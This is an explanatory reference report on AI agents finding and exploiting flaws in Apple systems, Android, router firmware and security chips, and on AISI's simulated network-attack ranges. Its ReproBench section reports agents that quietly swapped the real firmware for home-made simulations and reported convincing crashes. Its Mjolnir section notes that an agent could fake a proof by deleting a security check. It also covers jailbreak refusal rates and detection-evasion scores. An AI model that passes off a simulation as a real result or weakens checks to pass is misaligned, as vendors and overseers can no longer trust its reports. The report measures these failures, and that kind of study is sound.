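The flaws were also in parts of macOS whose source code Apple publishes, so finding them didn't depend on reverse engineering. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6, released on 27 July, nearly three months after Calif had its working exploit. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) then described the flaws and invited people and AI systems to build their own exploits before Calif presented its method in August. By then, Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March.

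Security researcher Matt Suiche had an agent running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, try to write an exploit for macOS 26.5.2 on an M5 Max computer. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) reports that after five days the agent could write to protected kernel memory and read some of it, and had worked out the kernel's randomised location nine times. But its attempt to gain root made the system unstable, so it never had a working exploit.

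The agent wrote that account itself, so its successes are less certain than if an independent verifier had confirmed them. The effort was also fairly small. *Calif MIE exploitation challenge* (2026), a work log, records 43 active hours and about 8.8 million tokens, less than a fifth of the limit in AISI's larger tests. A stronger model or a bigger budget might have finished the exploit. Still, the agent had a description of both flaws from the start and got stuck at the stage where Calif had needed its experts.

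In August, Calif built two macOS exploits that didn't need to bypass MIE. Apple had released an emergency update, macOS 26.6.1, to fix one flaw in Screen Sharing, a feature that lets people control a Mac from another computer. Calif compared the compiled program before and after the update, then built an exploit that worked on a live machine running 26.6. It repeated the process for an older Screen Sharing flaw, which Apple had fixed in July without announcing it. Esser (2026) writes in *Password Fiction* that the two exploits took about four hours in total, spread over a weekend.

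Both exploits gave root access over a network without a password, though the one for the August flaw needed an account name. Apple confirmed that the August flaw could let an attacker on the network sign in without valid credentials. Both exploits used logic flaws, which memory defences aren't designed to stop. They work only on Macs with Screen Sharing on, and a researcher's scan found about 40,000 such Macs reachable from the internet.

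Esser writes that nearly everyone involved was using an AI model, including the company Bynario, which had used GPT-5.5 to find a less serious Screen Sharing flaw. But Esser doesn't say how Calif divided the work between its model and its staff. Experts might have done something similar without AI, because the update fixed only one flaw and Apple had named the feature it was in.

### iPhones

Calif's most striking demonstrations are also the hardest to attribute to AI. At a conference in Paris on 16 October, its researchers took full control of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, the current version, with MIE active. This kind of takeover is called a jailbreak because it removes Apple's restrictions on the phone. Most jailbreaks disappear when the phone restarts, but this one did not. A week later, Calif jailbroke Apple's new iPhone Duo, running iOS 27.1, on the day it went on sale.

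Calif's *iPhone* (2026) contains videos of the October conference demonstrations and a promise to release everything "in due time". Apple's response is better evidence that the flaws were real. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026), Apple fixed most of them in its iOS 27.2 update of 26 October and credited Calif. The update fixed 163 vulnerabilities in all. Apple credited Anthropic's researchers on three of the fixes and OpenAI on four, so the AI companies are finding flaws in iOS too.

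In a video on 3 November, Calif showed a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, which switches off many features to protect people such as journalists from spyware. The owner had to accept a file from the attacker. Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) reports that the jailbreak remained active after the phone updated to iOS 27.2, the newest version, but that it was unclear whether it would work on a phone that already had the update.

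There is little evidence that AI helped with the jailbreaks. Dotekomanie's *Hackeři ukázali jailbreak iPhonu 18 Pro, tohle tady dlouho nebylo* (2026) says that Mythos reportedly helped to find the flaws, but gives no details. This is plausible because Mythos Preview was involved in the macOS exploit, which also had to overcome MIE. Until Calif publishes its method, though, the jailbreaks show that experts can still defeat Apple's best defences, but not that a model can.

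### Android

AI's role is clearer in an attack that Calif demonstrated on Android and iOS in September. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next, in this case through calls in the messaging app WeChat. In the demonstration, a Pixel 10a took over the WeChat account on an iPhone 17e, and the iPhone then did the same to another Pixel 10a. The victims didn't have to answer the call, but the attacker had to be on their friends list.

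Calif's AI found the flaw in July. The company says that AI did most of the work, while its staff decided what to target and how to test it safely. It says the first exploit took about two days. Its timeline shows that the staff finished that exploit a week after learning of the flaw, but WeChat had banned the team's accounts for four of those days. Tencent, which owns WeChat, blocked the attack for all users in August and later confirmed that an attacker could have used the flaw to run commands remotely.

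The worm controlled the WeChat account, not the whole phone. Calif says an attacker could get full control by combining the worm with other flaws Calif has reported. On 31 August, Calif had published a method for getting from an ordinary Android app to root on phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and several other brands, without stating what AI contributed. The phones listed for that method don't include Google's Pixels, which Calif used for the worm, so the two results together don't demonstrate a full takeover of any one phone.

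## Firmware in routers and other connected devices

Routers and cameras often run old software that manufacturers update infrequently, which makes them look like easier targets than iPhones. But in a 2026 test on 30 known flaws in such devices, AI agents triggered the flaw in the device's real software in only 16 of 450 runs. A few months later, a Belgian researcher used agents to help take over several home routers, in research that took less than a week. Much of the difference arose because the researcher had real devices to attack, while the agents in the test had to get the devices' software running by themselves.

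### Why firmware is hard to test

To try an exploit on Ubuntu, a tester can download the system and start it in a virtual machine. A router takes more work:

1. The tester has to find the exact firmware file, because a flaw may affect only some versions for one model. Manufacturers sometimes take old files down. When Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *FirmPilot*, used a public catalogue of 10,913 firmware files, 880 of the links no longer worked.
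2. The file has to be unpacked with the right tool, and some manufacturers encrypt their files in formats of their own.
3. The tester must then find the vulnerable program. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, one firmware file can contain thousands of programs, scripts, settings and web pages.
4. Finally, the program has to run somewhere other than the device.

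The last step, rehosting, means running the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor and hardware. The missing hardware causes more trouble than translating instructions from one type of processor to another. For example, a router's programs read its settings from a memory chip as they start, and a program that can't find the name of a network connection may quit. For one ASUS router, Shen and colleagues' system reconstructed 198 settings to get the web server running.

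A tester who owns the device can skip rehosting but must still connect debugging tools to it and wait for it to restart after each crash. Testers also can't buy every device model.

### What ReproBench asked agents to do

Most benchmarks give the agent a target that is already running. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent only the CVE number of a known flaw and internet access, so it had to do everything else, including getting the target running.

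The 30 flaws became public between 2020 and 2026 and affect products from 14 manufacturers, mostly routers. Ten are buffer overflows, where input too long for the memory set aside for it overwrites the data next to it. Ten are command injections, where the device runs part of an attacker's message as a command. The other ten let an attacker skip the login. The researchers chose only well-documented flaws in firmware they could obtain, so the set leaves out many of the hardest cases.

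Five models made three attempts at each flaw, for a total of 450 runs. Each run could earn up to 100 points for its work:

| Phase | Points |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about the flaw | 15 |
| Downloading the right firmware | 15 |
| Unpacking it | 15 |
| Identifying the vulnerable program | 15 |
| Getting the real program running | 20 |
| Triggering the flaw in it | 20 |

The overall score also includes the agent's written plan, which counts for a fifth. With a perfect plan and full marks in the first four phases, an agent would score

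0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68

without ever starting the device's software. The average scores therefore say little about whether a model could attack a device. The columns for running the program and triggering the flaw are more useful. They count the flaws, out of 30, on which a model's best attempt earned at least 15 of the 20 points.

| Model | Average score | Ran the real program | Triggered the real flaw | Average time per run |
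|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 7 | 5 | 25 minutes |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 | 17 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | 2 | 1 | 13 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 1 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 minutes |

MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, came second on average without getting near-full credit for running a single device's software.

Eight of the 150 combinations of flaw and model earned near-full credit for triggering the real flaw. These eight involve only five different flaws, two of which were unusually easy to set up. One is in a Xiaomi router that has the same type of processor as the test machine, so its software could run there without an emulator. The other is in software from MikroTik, which publishes a version of its router system for virtual machines. Each of these two flaws accounts for six of the 16 successful runs.

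GLM-5.2 produced the last four successes, on two D-Link routers and one Tenda router. In these runs it used an emulator and wrote substitutes for the missing hardware. Ten of the 16 successful runs in the study by He and colleagues used emulation, although they conclude that agents can succeed only on devices with the same type of processor as the test machine.

### Simulations in place of the real device

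In 204 runs (45.3%), the agent replaced the real firmware with a simulation. It wrote a small program with the same kind of flaw, attacked that program and reported the result. The crash was often genuine and the report convincing, but neither was evidence about the device. He et al. gave simulations no credit in the last two phases.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its plan that a Netgear router and its firmware were unavailable, and went straight to building a simulated server. The agent wasn't hiding the substitution, but it never checked its assumption by trying to download the firmware. The researchers labelled this run primarily as a failure to obtain firmware and secondarily as a simulation, so simulations may have occurred in more than 204 runs.

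The same assumption caused 14 of 15 runs on a Xiaomi flaw to fail. In the other run, the model tried the manufacturer's download site and found the firmware there.

Agents were most likely to simulate a flaw, rather than obtain the real firmware, when the flaw was easy to imitate. A short script can mimic a command injection, and half of the command-injection runs made no progress after gathering information. A buffer overflow depends on how the real program arranges its memory, so agents have more reason to get the firmware. They obtained it in 73% of the buffer-overflow runs.

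A verifier that only checked for a crash would have accepted many of these simulations. A manufacturer that receives an AI-written report about one of its routers could be misled in the same way, so it first needs to know whether the crash happened in its own program.

### Where the other runs failed

In 93 runs, the agent identified the vulnerable program but couldn't get it running, and often gave up after one or two errors. It failed to obtain the right firmware in another 75 runs, and failed to unpack or analyse it in 36 more. On one encrypted D-Link file, it used the correct decryption tool in only four of 15 runs.

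The phase scores show the same pattern. On each model's best attempt, agents averaged 13.9 of 15 points for gathering information, but 3.7 of 20 for running the program and 2.8 of 20 for triggering the flaw.

Models also failed to correct small mistakes. In a run on a D-Link range extender, GLM-5.2 downloaded and unpacked the firmware, then misspelled a command in its analysis script and never confirmed the flaw. It didn't try to run the device's software, yet it scored 59.2, well above the average.

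These failure counts are inexact. He and colleagues report that technical faults, such as errors at the model's provider, left 81 runs with no record of the agent's work, but they list only 15 runs as technical failures. Some of the other categories therefore probably include runs that failed because of technical faults.

### How far the scores apply to stronger models

None of the five models tested in ReproBench was among the strongest by late 2026. The test left out Mythos Preview and predates GPT-6 Astra. Only GPT-5.5 had a strong record on exploits, and ReproBench probably understates what it could do. Of its 90 runs, 35 left no record. The other 55 lasted four minutes and cost $1.25 on average, a small fraction of what its *ExploitGym* runs cost.

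All five models also used OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on KEX-bench's Linux tasks with Claude Code, so different software might have raised its score here too. On the other hand, the grader was an AI model, and He and colleagues support its reliability with three worked examples rather than a measured error rate. The successes are still fairly convincing because the grader had to cite a file or log entry for every point it gave.

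Triggering a flaw also falls short of writing a working exploit. For a buffer overflow, a crash was enough to count as triggering the flaw. In the Xiaomi runs, the agents went further and got the router's real program to run a command with root privileges. That is close to a working exploit, although the program was running on the test machine rather than on a router.

### What specialised tools add

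Much of the difficulty in rehosting firmware seems to come from the tools rather than the model. Shen and colleagues built FirmPilot, which divides the job among five agents. One searches for information about the device, another plans the work, and the other three propose changes to the startup files, the stored settings and the network connections. The system then restarts the firmware and checks whether it responds, rather than relying on the agents to report success.

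The researchers tried FirmPilot on 10,033 firmware files, allowing 40 minutes for each. They compared it with a general-purpose coding agent and with FirmAE, an older tool that follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

| System | Files whose web service responded |
|---|---|
| FirmPilot | 52.39% |
| FirmAE | 25.49% |
| General coding agent | 5.43% |

The general agent, Claude Code, did far worse than the older tool, even though it used about 291 times as many tokens per file as FirmPilot. Shen and colleagues state that all their agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so this result doesn't measure the performance of Anthropic's models.

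DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the lowest-scoring model in ReproBench, where it got near-full credit for running the real program on one flaw in 30. With FirmPilot's structure, the same model got more than half the files to respond. The tests aren't equivalent, because FirmPilot started with the firmware already downloaded and needed only a response from the device's web service, not from a particular vulnerable program. Still, the comparison suggests that ReproBench's low rehosting scores are partly due to general-purpose tools.

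FirmPilot's results depended most on its planning agent, which chooses the order of the work. When the researchers replaced that agent with a fixed sequence of steps, FirmPilot lost 2,472 of its 5,256 successes. The agents help most with unfamiliar devices. On 1,122 files that suit FirmAE's rules, FirmPilot's advantage was much smaller, with the success rate rising only from 79.4% to 82.2%.

Getting a response from a device is still far from controlling it. The researchers ran a public set of router attacks against the 5,256 rehosted systems and confirmed 193 findings by hand. Of these, 163 were login weaknesses, such as default passwords, and only 30 were known vulnerabilities.

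Zhang and colleagues built FirmHive for an earlier step, finding flaws by reading the firmware. A single agent tends to lose information it read earlier as it follows a flaw from a startup script through a settings file to a compiled program. In FirmHive, any agent can pass a folder, file or function to a new agent with an empty memory, and all the agents record their findings in a shared store.

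FirmHive identified 1,802 vulnerabilities in a widely used set of firmware, about one and a half times as many as the best existing tools. About 71% of its reports were correct, which is accurate enough to be useful to an expert, though roughly three in ten would still waste the expert's time. FirmHive doesn't write exploits, so the 1,802 findings are leads to investigate and don't show how many could be used to break into a device.

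Individual researchers are building similar systems. Babcock, who has reported several router vulnerabilities to a manufacturer, used AI to help get the firmware running in an emulator and says this made the research practical. OrangeCon's *0days on a Shoestring* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes how one engineer spent a few months building a semi-autonomous system to find and exploit flaws in consumer devices. The system uses "junk hardware", cheap second-hand devices that remove the need to run the firmware in an emulator.

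### A 94.5% score on a deliberately insecure system

Success rates are much higher in some firmware tests. In *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded in 94.5% of attacks on IoTGoat, which imitates a badly protected device. Across IoTGoat and another deliberately insecure system, 95.0% of 260 attacks succeeded, and most took less than two minutes.

IoTGoat's makers deliberately included vulnerabilities to teach people about common security mistakes. It also comes ready to run, which removes the obstacles that stopped most agents in ReproBench. One agent scans the system and looks up its programs in a public database of exploits. A second agent chooses a script from the results and runs it. The database had six scripts for one of the programs.

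The test therefore measures whether agents can choose existing attacks and run them in a sensible order. This skill is useful because some of the attacks needed a password that an earlier one had captured. But the agents didn't have to discover a flaw or write an exploit for it. At least two of the ten types of attack also don't take control of a device, since one listens to network traffic and another knocks a service offline.

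The result falls short on all three questions from the start of this reference. The target wasn't current, its defences were weak by design, and one of the system's own agents judged from the output whether each attack had worked. The 94.5% is a warning for owners of devices with default passwords and old, published flaws, but it is almost no evidence of how well agents would do against an up-to-date router.

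### The Broadcom WiFi flaw

Stronger evidence about home devices comes from the Belgian researcher Quentin Kaiser. At a Paris conference on 16 October 2026, he presented a flaw in the chipmaker Broadcom's software for WPS, the feature that connects a device to WiFi at the push of a button. An attacker within radio range can use the flaw to run code on a router without knowing the WiFi password.

In *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers*, Kaiser (2026) demonstrates two working exploits on video. One retrieved the WiFi password from an Orange Belgium router. Kaiser then used it to join the network, which confirmed that the password was correct. The other gave Kaiser a remote command line on a router from Proximus, another Belgian provider.

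Customers were using both router models, and neither had a fix as of 15 October. Kaiser estimates that about 1.5 million routers in Belgium are affected but calls the figure "napkin math". Cybernews' *Secret Broadcom chip flaw lets nearby hackers take over millions of routers* lists affected devices from manufacturers including Cisco, TP-Link, Netgear, Nokia and ZTE.

Not every recent router is vulnerable. Kaiser also walked around Paris listening to the signals of nearby networks. Clubic's *Faille Wi-Fi critique* reports that Orange's Livebox 5 appeared unpatched, while the newer Livebox 6 had the fix.

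Broadcom told Kaiser that it had known about the flaw since 2018, so it wasn't a zero-day for Broadcom. But the flaw had no CVE number or public advisory, so most device owners had no more warning than they would have had of a zero-day.

### What the agents did and what Kaiser did

Kaiser says the research took less than a week with frontier AI models and would have taken months without them. Clubic puts the cost of the AI at €103, which doesn't include Kaiser's time or the routers.

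PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, summarises an experiment that Kaiser described in July. This is the clearest account of how a human and an AI agent divided the work. Kaiser gave the agent access to a Netgear cable modem, debugging tools and Ghidra, a reverse-engineering program, and wrote guidance about the target. The agent then did much of the analysis, found vulnerabilities, developed working exploits and tested them on the real modem.

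This was probably part of the same research. Kaiser sent Broadcom the first report on 18 July, two days before PentesterLab's summary, and two Netgear models are on the list of affected routers. However, PentesterLab doesn't identify the flaws. It also isn't clear how much the agents contributed to the Orange and Proximus exploits. Kaiser handled the reports to Broadcom and the internet providers.

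Other researchers prepare their agents similarly. Claroty, a security company, connected its agent to Ghidra and gave it detailed instructions for reverse engineering programs. This preparation provides much of what the agents in ReproBench lacked. Kaiser's agent, for example, had a running target from the start and couldn't easily mistake a simulation for the real device.

Kaiser's result nearly confirms Heelan's January prediction about routers and cameras, although an expert prepared the work. It also shows that counting exploits can understate the risk from firmware, because many manufacturers build their products on the same chip software and one flaw can expose dozens of brands.

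### Devices that will not be fixed

Broadcom replied to Kaiser on 28 July that a patch was available and that manufacturers of affected devices should contact the company. According to Kaiser, Broadcom had quietly released an incomplete patch in 2018 and then recommended that manufacturers switch to different software, so manufacturers that never switched still had the flaw in their devices.

Some of Broadcom's older chips have no newer software to switch to. Kaiser calls the flaw a "forever day" on these chips because no fix will ever come. Devices with other affected chips can still get a fix, but TechRadar's *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk* notes that each manufacturer would have to do the work, sometimes for products it stopped supporting years ago.

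Broadcom offered nothing for the devices that can't be fixed. It refused to request a CVE number, saying the software was obsolete and out of support. It also declined to show Kaiser the notice it said it had sent to manufacturers. Kaiser then asked CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates vulnerability reports, to step in. CERT/CC closed the case the same day because Broadcom has the authority to assign CVE numbers for its own products. TechRadar notes that Broadcom's side is known only from Kaiser's account.

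A flaw without a CVE number doesn't appear on the lists that many organisations use to decide what to update or replace. Owners can do little about it themselves. Changing the WiFi password doesn't help, and turning off WPS may not help either.

Even flaws with public exploits can remain in the newest firmware. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* describes a study of 3,569 firmware versions for 566 router and camera models. The researchers found 422 cases in which a public exploit worked on a device it wasn't known to affect. They estimate that more than a million internet-connected devices may be vulnerable even with the latest firmware. An attacker may therefore not need a zero-day to compromise many of these devices.

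## Boot firmware, security chips and phone firmware

Kaiser's WiFi flaw will stay on some old chips because Broadcom no longer writes software for them. A flaw in the first code a chip runs can also be permanent, because that code is built into the chip and nobody can change it after manufacture. AI agents have found dozens of flaws in the firmware and circuits of security chips, mostly in code that runs later and that manufacturers can still update. There is much less evidence that agents can write working exploits for such chips.

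### Secure boot and the root of trust

Secure boot keeps a machine from starting software that someone has altered. It works as a chain:

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program from read-only memory, called the boot ROM.
2. The boot ROM checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware, using a key that is also fixed in the chip. Only the holder of a matching secret key can produce a valid signature, and changing the firmware makes it invalid.
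3. If the signature is valid, the new firmware runs and checks the next stage in the same way.

Nothing checks the first boot stage, so every later check depends on it. This stage, called the root of trust, may be a separate chip or part of a larger one. It usually also protects secret keys and records which firmware it started, so it can prove to another computer that the machine is running the right software. An attacker who broke it might run their own firmware, steal the keys or make a compromised machine appear to be running the right software.

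Manufacturers can update the later boot stages, but a flaw in the boot ROM or the circuits stays in every chip they have sold. The best time to find such a flaw is before the factory makes the chip.

### How Mjolnir searches for flaws

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, built a system of agents that searches three open-source projects for flaws, in both the permanent parts and the ones that manufacturers can update. Caliptra is a root of trust for datacentre chips, OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks, and OpenPRoT checks the firmware of a server's other components. The work goes through six steps:

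1. The agents receive a threat model, a document of at most 90 lines that lists what the chip must protect and what an attacker could control. One agent studies the project and writes a summary for the others.
2. A separate agent audits each source file and reports possible flaws. It can search the rest of the code but not the web.
3. Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
4. A reviewing agent tries to reject each report. It must assume that any code it can't find is safe, and it can call a flaw exploitable only if it can argue the case step by step from the source code.
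5. For each report that survives, an agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw, using the project's own testing tools.
6. An automatic check confirms that the agent ran something and changed only test files. The reviewing agent then inspects the test and its output.

Without the last step, an agent could "prove" a flaw by deleting the security check that prevents it. It could also test a stand-in for the real code, as many agents did with routers in *ReproBench*.

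### Flaws that cause no crash

Many security tests detect flaws by looking for crashes, so they miss many of the flaws that matter in a root of trust. One Caliptra flaw let unprivileged callers use commands reserved for privileged callers. It corrupted no memory, and the firmware kept running normally.

A verifier for such a flaw has to test the security rule itself, in this case whether the firmware refuses the command. Carlini and colleagues had the same difficulty in ordinary software, where their tools could confirm memory flaws almost perfectly but had nothing obvious to detect for logic flaws.

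A crash can also be a false alarm here, because these chips restart themselves afterwards. Mjolnir's auditors therefore report a crash only if it could give an attacker lasting control or cause damage that survives the restart.

The agents also need information about which oddities in the code are deliberate. An attacker with physical access to the chip can briefly disturb its power, which may make it skip an instruction or misread a bit. OpenTitan guards against this by repeating some checks and storing "true" and "false" as numbers that differ in eight bits, instead of as 1 and 0. Without the reason for the repeated checks, a model may report the second check as a mistake or overlook places where one is missing.

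### What the agents found

Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown, security-relevant flaws. Of these, 37 came from repeated scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware, the part that keeps running after startup. The other 27, including five in the design of OpenTitan's circuits, came from single scans of five other targets.

The number of separate flaws is lower, because MacDonald and colleagues counted a flaw again when another run found it. For example, the 24 confirmed findings from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cover about 16 distinct flaws, and two of Claude Sonnet 5.5's three confirmed findings duplicate Flash's. Removing these duplicates leaves at most about 54 separate flaws. Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger Google model, may have found many more real flaws, since the maintainers labelled only 12 of the roughly 68 findings that it left open.

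Three Caliptra maintainers labelled the runtime firmware findings without knowing which system had produced each one. They judged all 24 of Flash's findings, 10 of Argon's 12 and all three of Sonnet's to be real. When Flash worked as a single agent without Mjolnir's structure, between 67% and 79% of its labelled findings were real.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. More than one maintainer labelled 56 of the findings, and their labels agreed only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The main labeller accepted missing countermeasures as flaws, while the second gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the finding on its own. The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves and ruled 20 of them real. Without the disputed cases, all 18 of Flash's remaining findings were correct, so the agents were good at spotting where code broke the project's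 rules. Fewer of the findings would be usable by an attacker, but nobody has measured how many.

The researchers also tested Mjolnir on 34 flaws that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the Gemini models' training data ended.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the auditing agents | 18 | 19 |
| Wrongly dismissed in review | 8 | 2 |
| Left at the end | 10 | 17 |
| Left with a passing test | 8 | 17 |
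| Best single agent, for comparison | 7 | 12 |

The two models were almost equally good at noticing the flaws. Nearly all the difference came from the review, where Flash rejected eight real flaws. Seven of them never reached the testing stage, and the eighth was serious enough to have its own CVE number. Sonnet's reviewer was even stricter, closing 97% of the reports on the runtime firmware. That left an average of one report per run, which makes its perfect precision less impressive than it sounds.

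Argon found all five of the known flaws with CVE numbers and 12 of the 22 that maintainers had fixed without one. It missed all seven improvements to the chip's hardening. The researchers ran this test only once per model, and results vary a good deal between runs. In five Flash scans of the runtime firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues turned up in only one scan.

Repeating a scan is affordable. Argon's scans of the runtime firmware cost about $31 each. Flash's scans cost $180, despite its lower price per token, because it read more than five times as much text.

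### Why a passing test is not an attack on a chip

Mjolnir never attacked a real chip. Its firmware tests ran on developers' computers, with software standing in for the hardware, and its circuit tests simulated one module at a time. One agent reported a flaw in Caliptra firmware after its test gained access it shouldn't have had. The maintainers rejected the report because the real circuits would have blocked that access.

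Reading firmware without running it on the device can mislead an agent in the same way. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), an agent saw blank encryption keys in a device's firmware and reported a Bluetooth vulnerability. The human operator made it check the device's behaviour, and the agent found it had been wrong. It also asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, so it could check its findings.

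Tests without hardware also miss real flaws. They can't reproduce an attack that disturbs the power supply, so they can't show that a defence against it is missing.

Even a correct test shows only that the code breaks one rule. To attack a deployed Caliptra chip, an attacker would first need a way to send it commands, which normally come from the larger chip around it, and would then have to turn the broken rule into useful access. Mjolnir's 64 findings are therefore vulnerabilities, most with a proof of concept, rather than working exploits, which MacDonald and colleagues did not try to build.

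### Anthropic's smartphone claim

Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview's firmware exploits gave root access to smartphones. This claim goes further because it describes control of actual devices, but Carlini and colleagues devoted only part of one sentence to it.

They don't say which firmware was at fault. It could have been the code that starts the phone, the modem's software or something else the manufacturer had added. They also don't say whether the attack works over the internet, which would be far more dangerous than one that requires holding an unlocked phone, or how much of the exploit the model wrote by itself.

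Root access may not expose everything on a phone either. Android Authority explains that Pixels, iPhones and many phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips keep their most sensitive secrets in a separate security processor. Other phones protect them in an isolated part of the main chip.

A short announcement can answer most of these questions. Mohammed's *Critical Security Flaw Exposes Millions of MediaTek-Powered Android Phones* describes a flaw that the security company Ledger found in how some MediaTek phone chips start up. It reports that an attacker with a USB connection could extract the phone's PIN and storage keys in less than 45 seconds, and that MediaTek had issued a fix. Anthropic's claim would be much more useful with the same details, though the Ledger case isn't evidence about AI.

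Anthropic's later disclosures haven't filled the gap. Its public dashboard listed 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 projects as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it wouldn't include a flaw in a phone maker's closed-source firmware.

The dashboard gives some indication of how reliable Anthropic's unpublished findings are. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers often rated severity lower than Claude did. Among findings rated by both, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers did so for 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Given the confirmation rate, the phone flaws probably exist, and Mythos Preview's other exploits make it plausible that Anthropic did get root. However, the claim doesn't show which phones are at risk, or from whom.

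Cellebrite's *The Myths of Claude Mythos and the Future of Digital Forensics* is more sceptical, arguing that code-analysis tools lack information about the surrounding hardware safeguards, which determine whether an exploit will work. Cellebrite sells tools for getting into locked phones, so it benefits if that work stays difficult. Mjolnir's results partly support the paper's argument, since the share of Flash's findings that were real fell from 100% to 76% without the threat model. But they also show that experts can supply much of the missing information in a document of no more than 90 lines.

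### PC boot firmware, server controllers and modems

For PCs, servers and phone modems, the clearest AI results are again mostly flaws rather than working exploits.

Older PCs started up using firmware called the BIOS, which didn't check the program that loads the operating system. According to Microsoft, attackers exploited this with malicious loaders called bootkits. UEFI, the standard that began to replace the BIOS in 2006, made it possible to check the loader before running it.

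In 2025, Microsoft's AI tools found 11 vulnerabilities in GRUB2, a boot loader that many Linux systems use, and nine in U-Boot and Barebox, which start smaller devices. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use such flaws to get past Secure Boot, the PC version of the chain of checks. But according to *AI Vulnerability Finding*, none was exploitable as it stood, and those in U-Boot and Barebox required physical access. All three loaders are open source and separate from the UEFI firmware that PC makers write.

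The firmware security company Binarly (2026) has collected 80,000 UEFI images and reports that 98% of the firmware released in 2025 contains at least one high-severity vulnerability. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, says that antivirus software and disk encryption offer little protection once an attacker has broken the boot chain. In August, Binarly's *Can AI Hack Firmware?* (2026) evaluated language models on discovering UEFI flaws, but not on exploiting them.

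In *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, Arteris, which sells chip technology, notes that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced no UEFI, BIOS or modem findings. It concludes that AI's demonstrated ability stops where software meets hardware. Mjolnir's agents have since found five flaws in OpenTitan's circuits, so this limit no longer holds for finding flaws. However, the agents could read the full design, which an outsider studying a commercial chip would not have.

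Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and monitor the machine remotely. In *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026), a model used vulnerabilities catalogued in 2023 to take control of a physical test server through its management controller. This is the closest of these results to a real takeover, but it is weak evidence about up-to-date machines because the flaws were old and the server's software was misconfigured.

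A phone's modem, or baseband, handles its radio signals and passes data to the main processor. It is an attractive target because it receives messages from outside the phone and, according to *ARIstoteles* (2026), lacks common mitigations. That description is based on iPhones running iOS 12 to 14, so newer modems may have better protection.

Newer modems still crash. *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026) describes tests on eight commercial 5G phones, in which a fake base station sent correctly formed messages containing values outside the permitted range. Some modems crashed and others failed to connect. These results are proofs of concept, however much of the work AI did. To reach the data on the phone, an attacker would still have to turn a crash into control of the modem, then break from the modem into the main processor.

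## From a working exploit to a real attack

A Linux root exploit alone may not be enough to steal a company's customer records, because the records may be on a machine where the attacker has no account. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the best evidence so far on whether a model can carry out more of the attack. Two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. However, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

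### What an attacker needs besides an exploit

A real attack usually requires four more things:

- A way in. The attacker needs a first foothold, such as a stolen password or a flaw in a server that faces the internet.
- Reliability. An exploit that works on one version of a system may crash another, and a crash can alert the owner.
- Movement between machines. The first computer rarely holds what the attacker wants, so they have to find accounts, passwords or further flaws that lead to the next one.
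- Avoiding detection. Security software and staff look for unusual activity and can cut an attacker off before they reach their goal.

Models aren't improving at all of these equally. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of short, separate tasks. The average success rate rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. The first two sets are now too easy to measure further progress, but the evasion tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

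An attacker also needs a model that will comply. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that the model doesn't refuse are still subject to separate filters and account monitoring.

Those outside filters don't prevent the misuse of open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites AISI's estimate that these models are four to six months behind the best ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so open models would match it between January and March 2027 if that gap holds. The NCSC itself predicts only that this will probably happen during 2027.

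### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI concluded that the model could attack weak networks of that size by itself once somebody had gained access.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's Windows accounts and computers are split into three separately administered groups, for office work, network management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and security software on individual computers (endpoint protection) monitors for attacks.

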